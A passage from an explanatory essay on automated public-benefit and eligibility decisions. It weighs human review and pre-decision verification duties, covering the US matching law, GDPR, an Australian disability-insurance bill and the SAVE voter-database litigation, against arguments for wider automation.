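Review can supply missing facts if the person affected is allowed to submit new evidence and the reviewer can act on it. South Africa's grant applicants were not allowed to submit new evidence. The American matching law gives people a chance to respond before they lose money, while the GDPR's right to contest a decision may help only afterwards.

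Neither duty helps to find people the system has missed. Verifying every suspected emigrant will not identify someone who left by ferry and never appeared in the airline data.

### The case for wider automation

Governments want consistency as well as savings from automation. Green criticizes human oversight but accepts that officials' discretion can produce biased or arbitrary decisions. A rule that always requires human involvement can therefore bring back the errors that automation was meant to remove. It also slows decisions for applicants who would have been approved anyway.

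The British government argued that the old version of Article 22 was unclear and discouraged useful automation. The European Commission justified delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties partly by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In California, business groups opposed the 2025 bill as costly and too broad, and Newsom objected that it would burden even businesses that use harmless tools.

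These objections are reasonable against rules that treat every automated decision alike, but weaker against a duty to verify before harming someone. The American matching law requires verification only for adverse actions, so an agency can still use a match to approve a payment quickly. Approvals can be wrong too, and Michigan's unverified claims during the pandemic were very expensive, but a mistaken approval doesn't leave an eligible family without money.

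An Australian bill on disability insurance would let computers go beyond checking facts and make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion, according to iTnews. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgement and make them harder to review.

In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE system, finding that agencies had combined citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable". The Supreme Court suspended her order on 25 September by six votes to three, as CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter* reported. The majority thought that the challengers' claims would probably fail and that blocking SAVE made it harder for the government to fulfil its duty to answer states' requests about voters' citizenship. Justice Ketanji Brown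 Jackson dissented, arguing that burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters was the greater harm. The system can operate while the case continues, though federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before an election.
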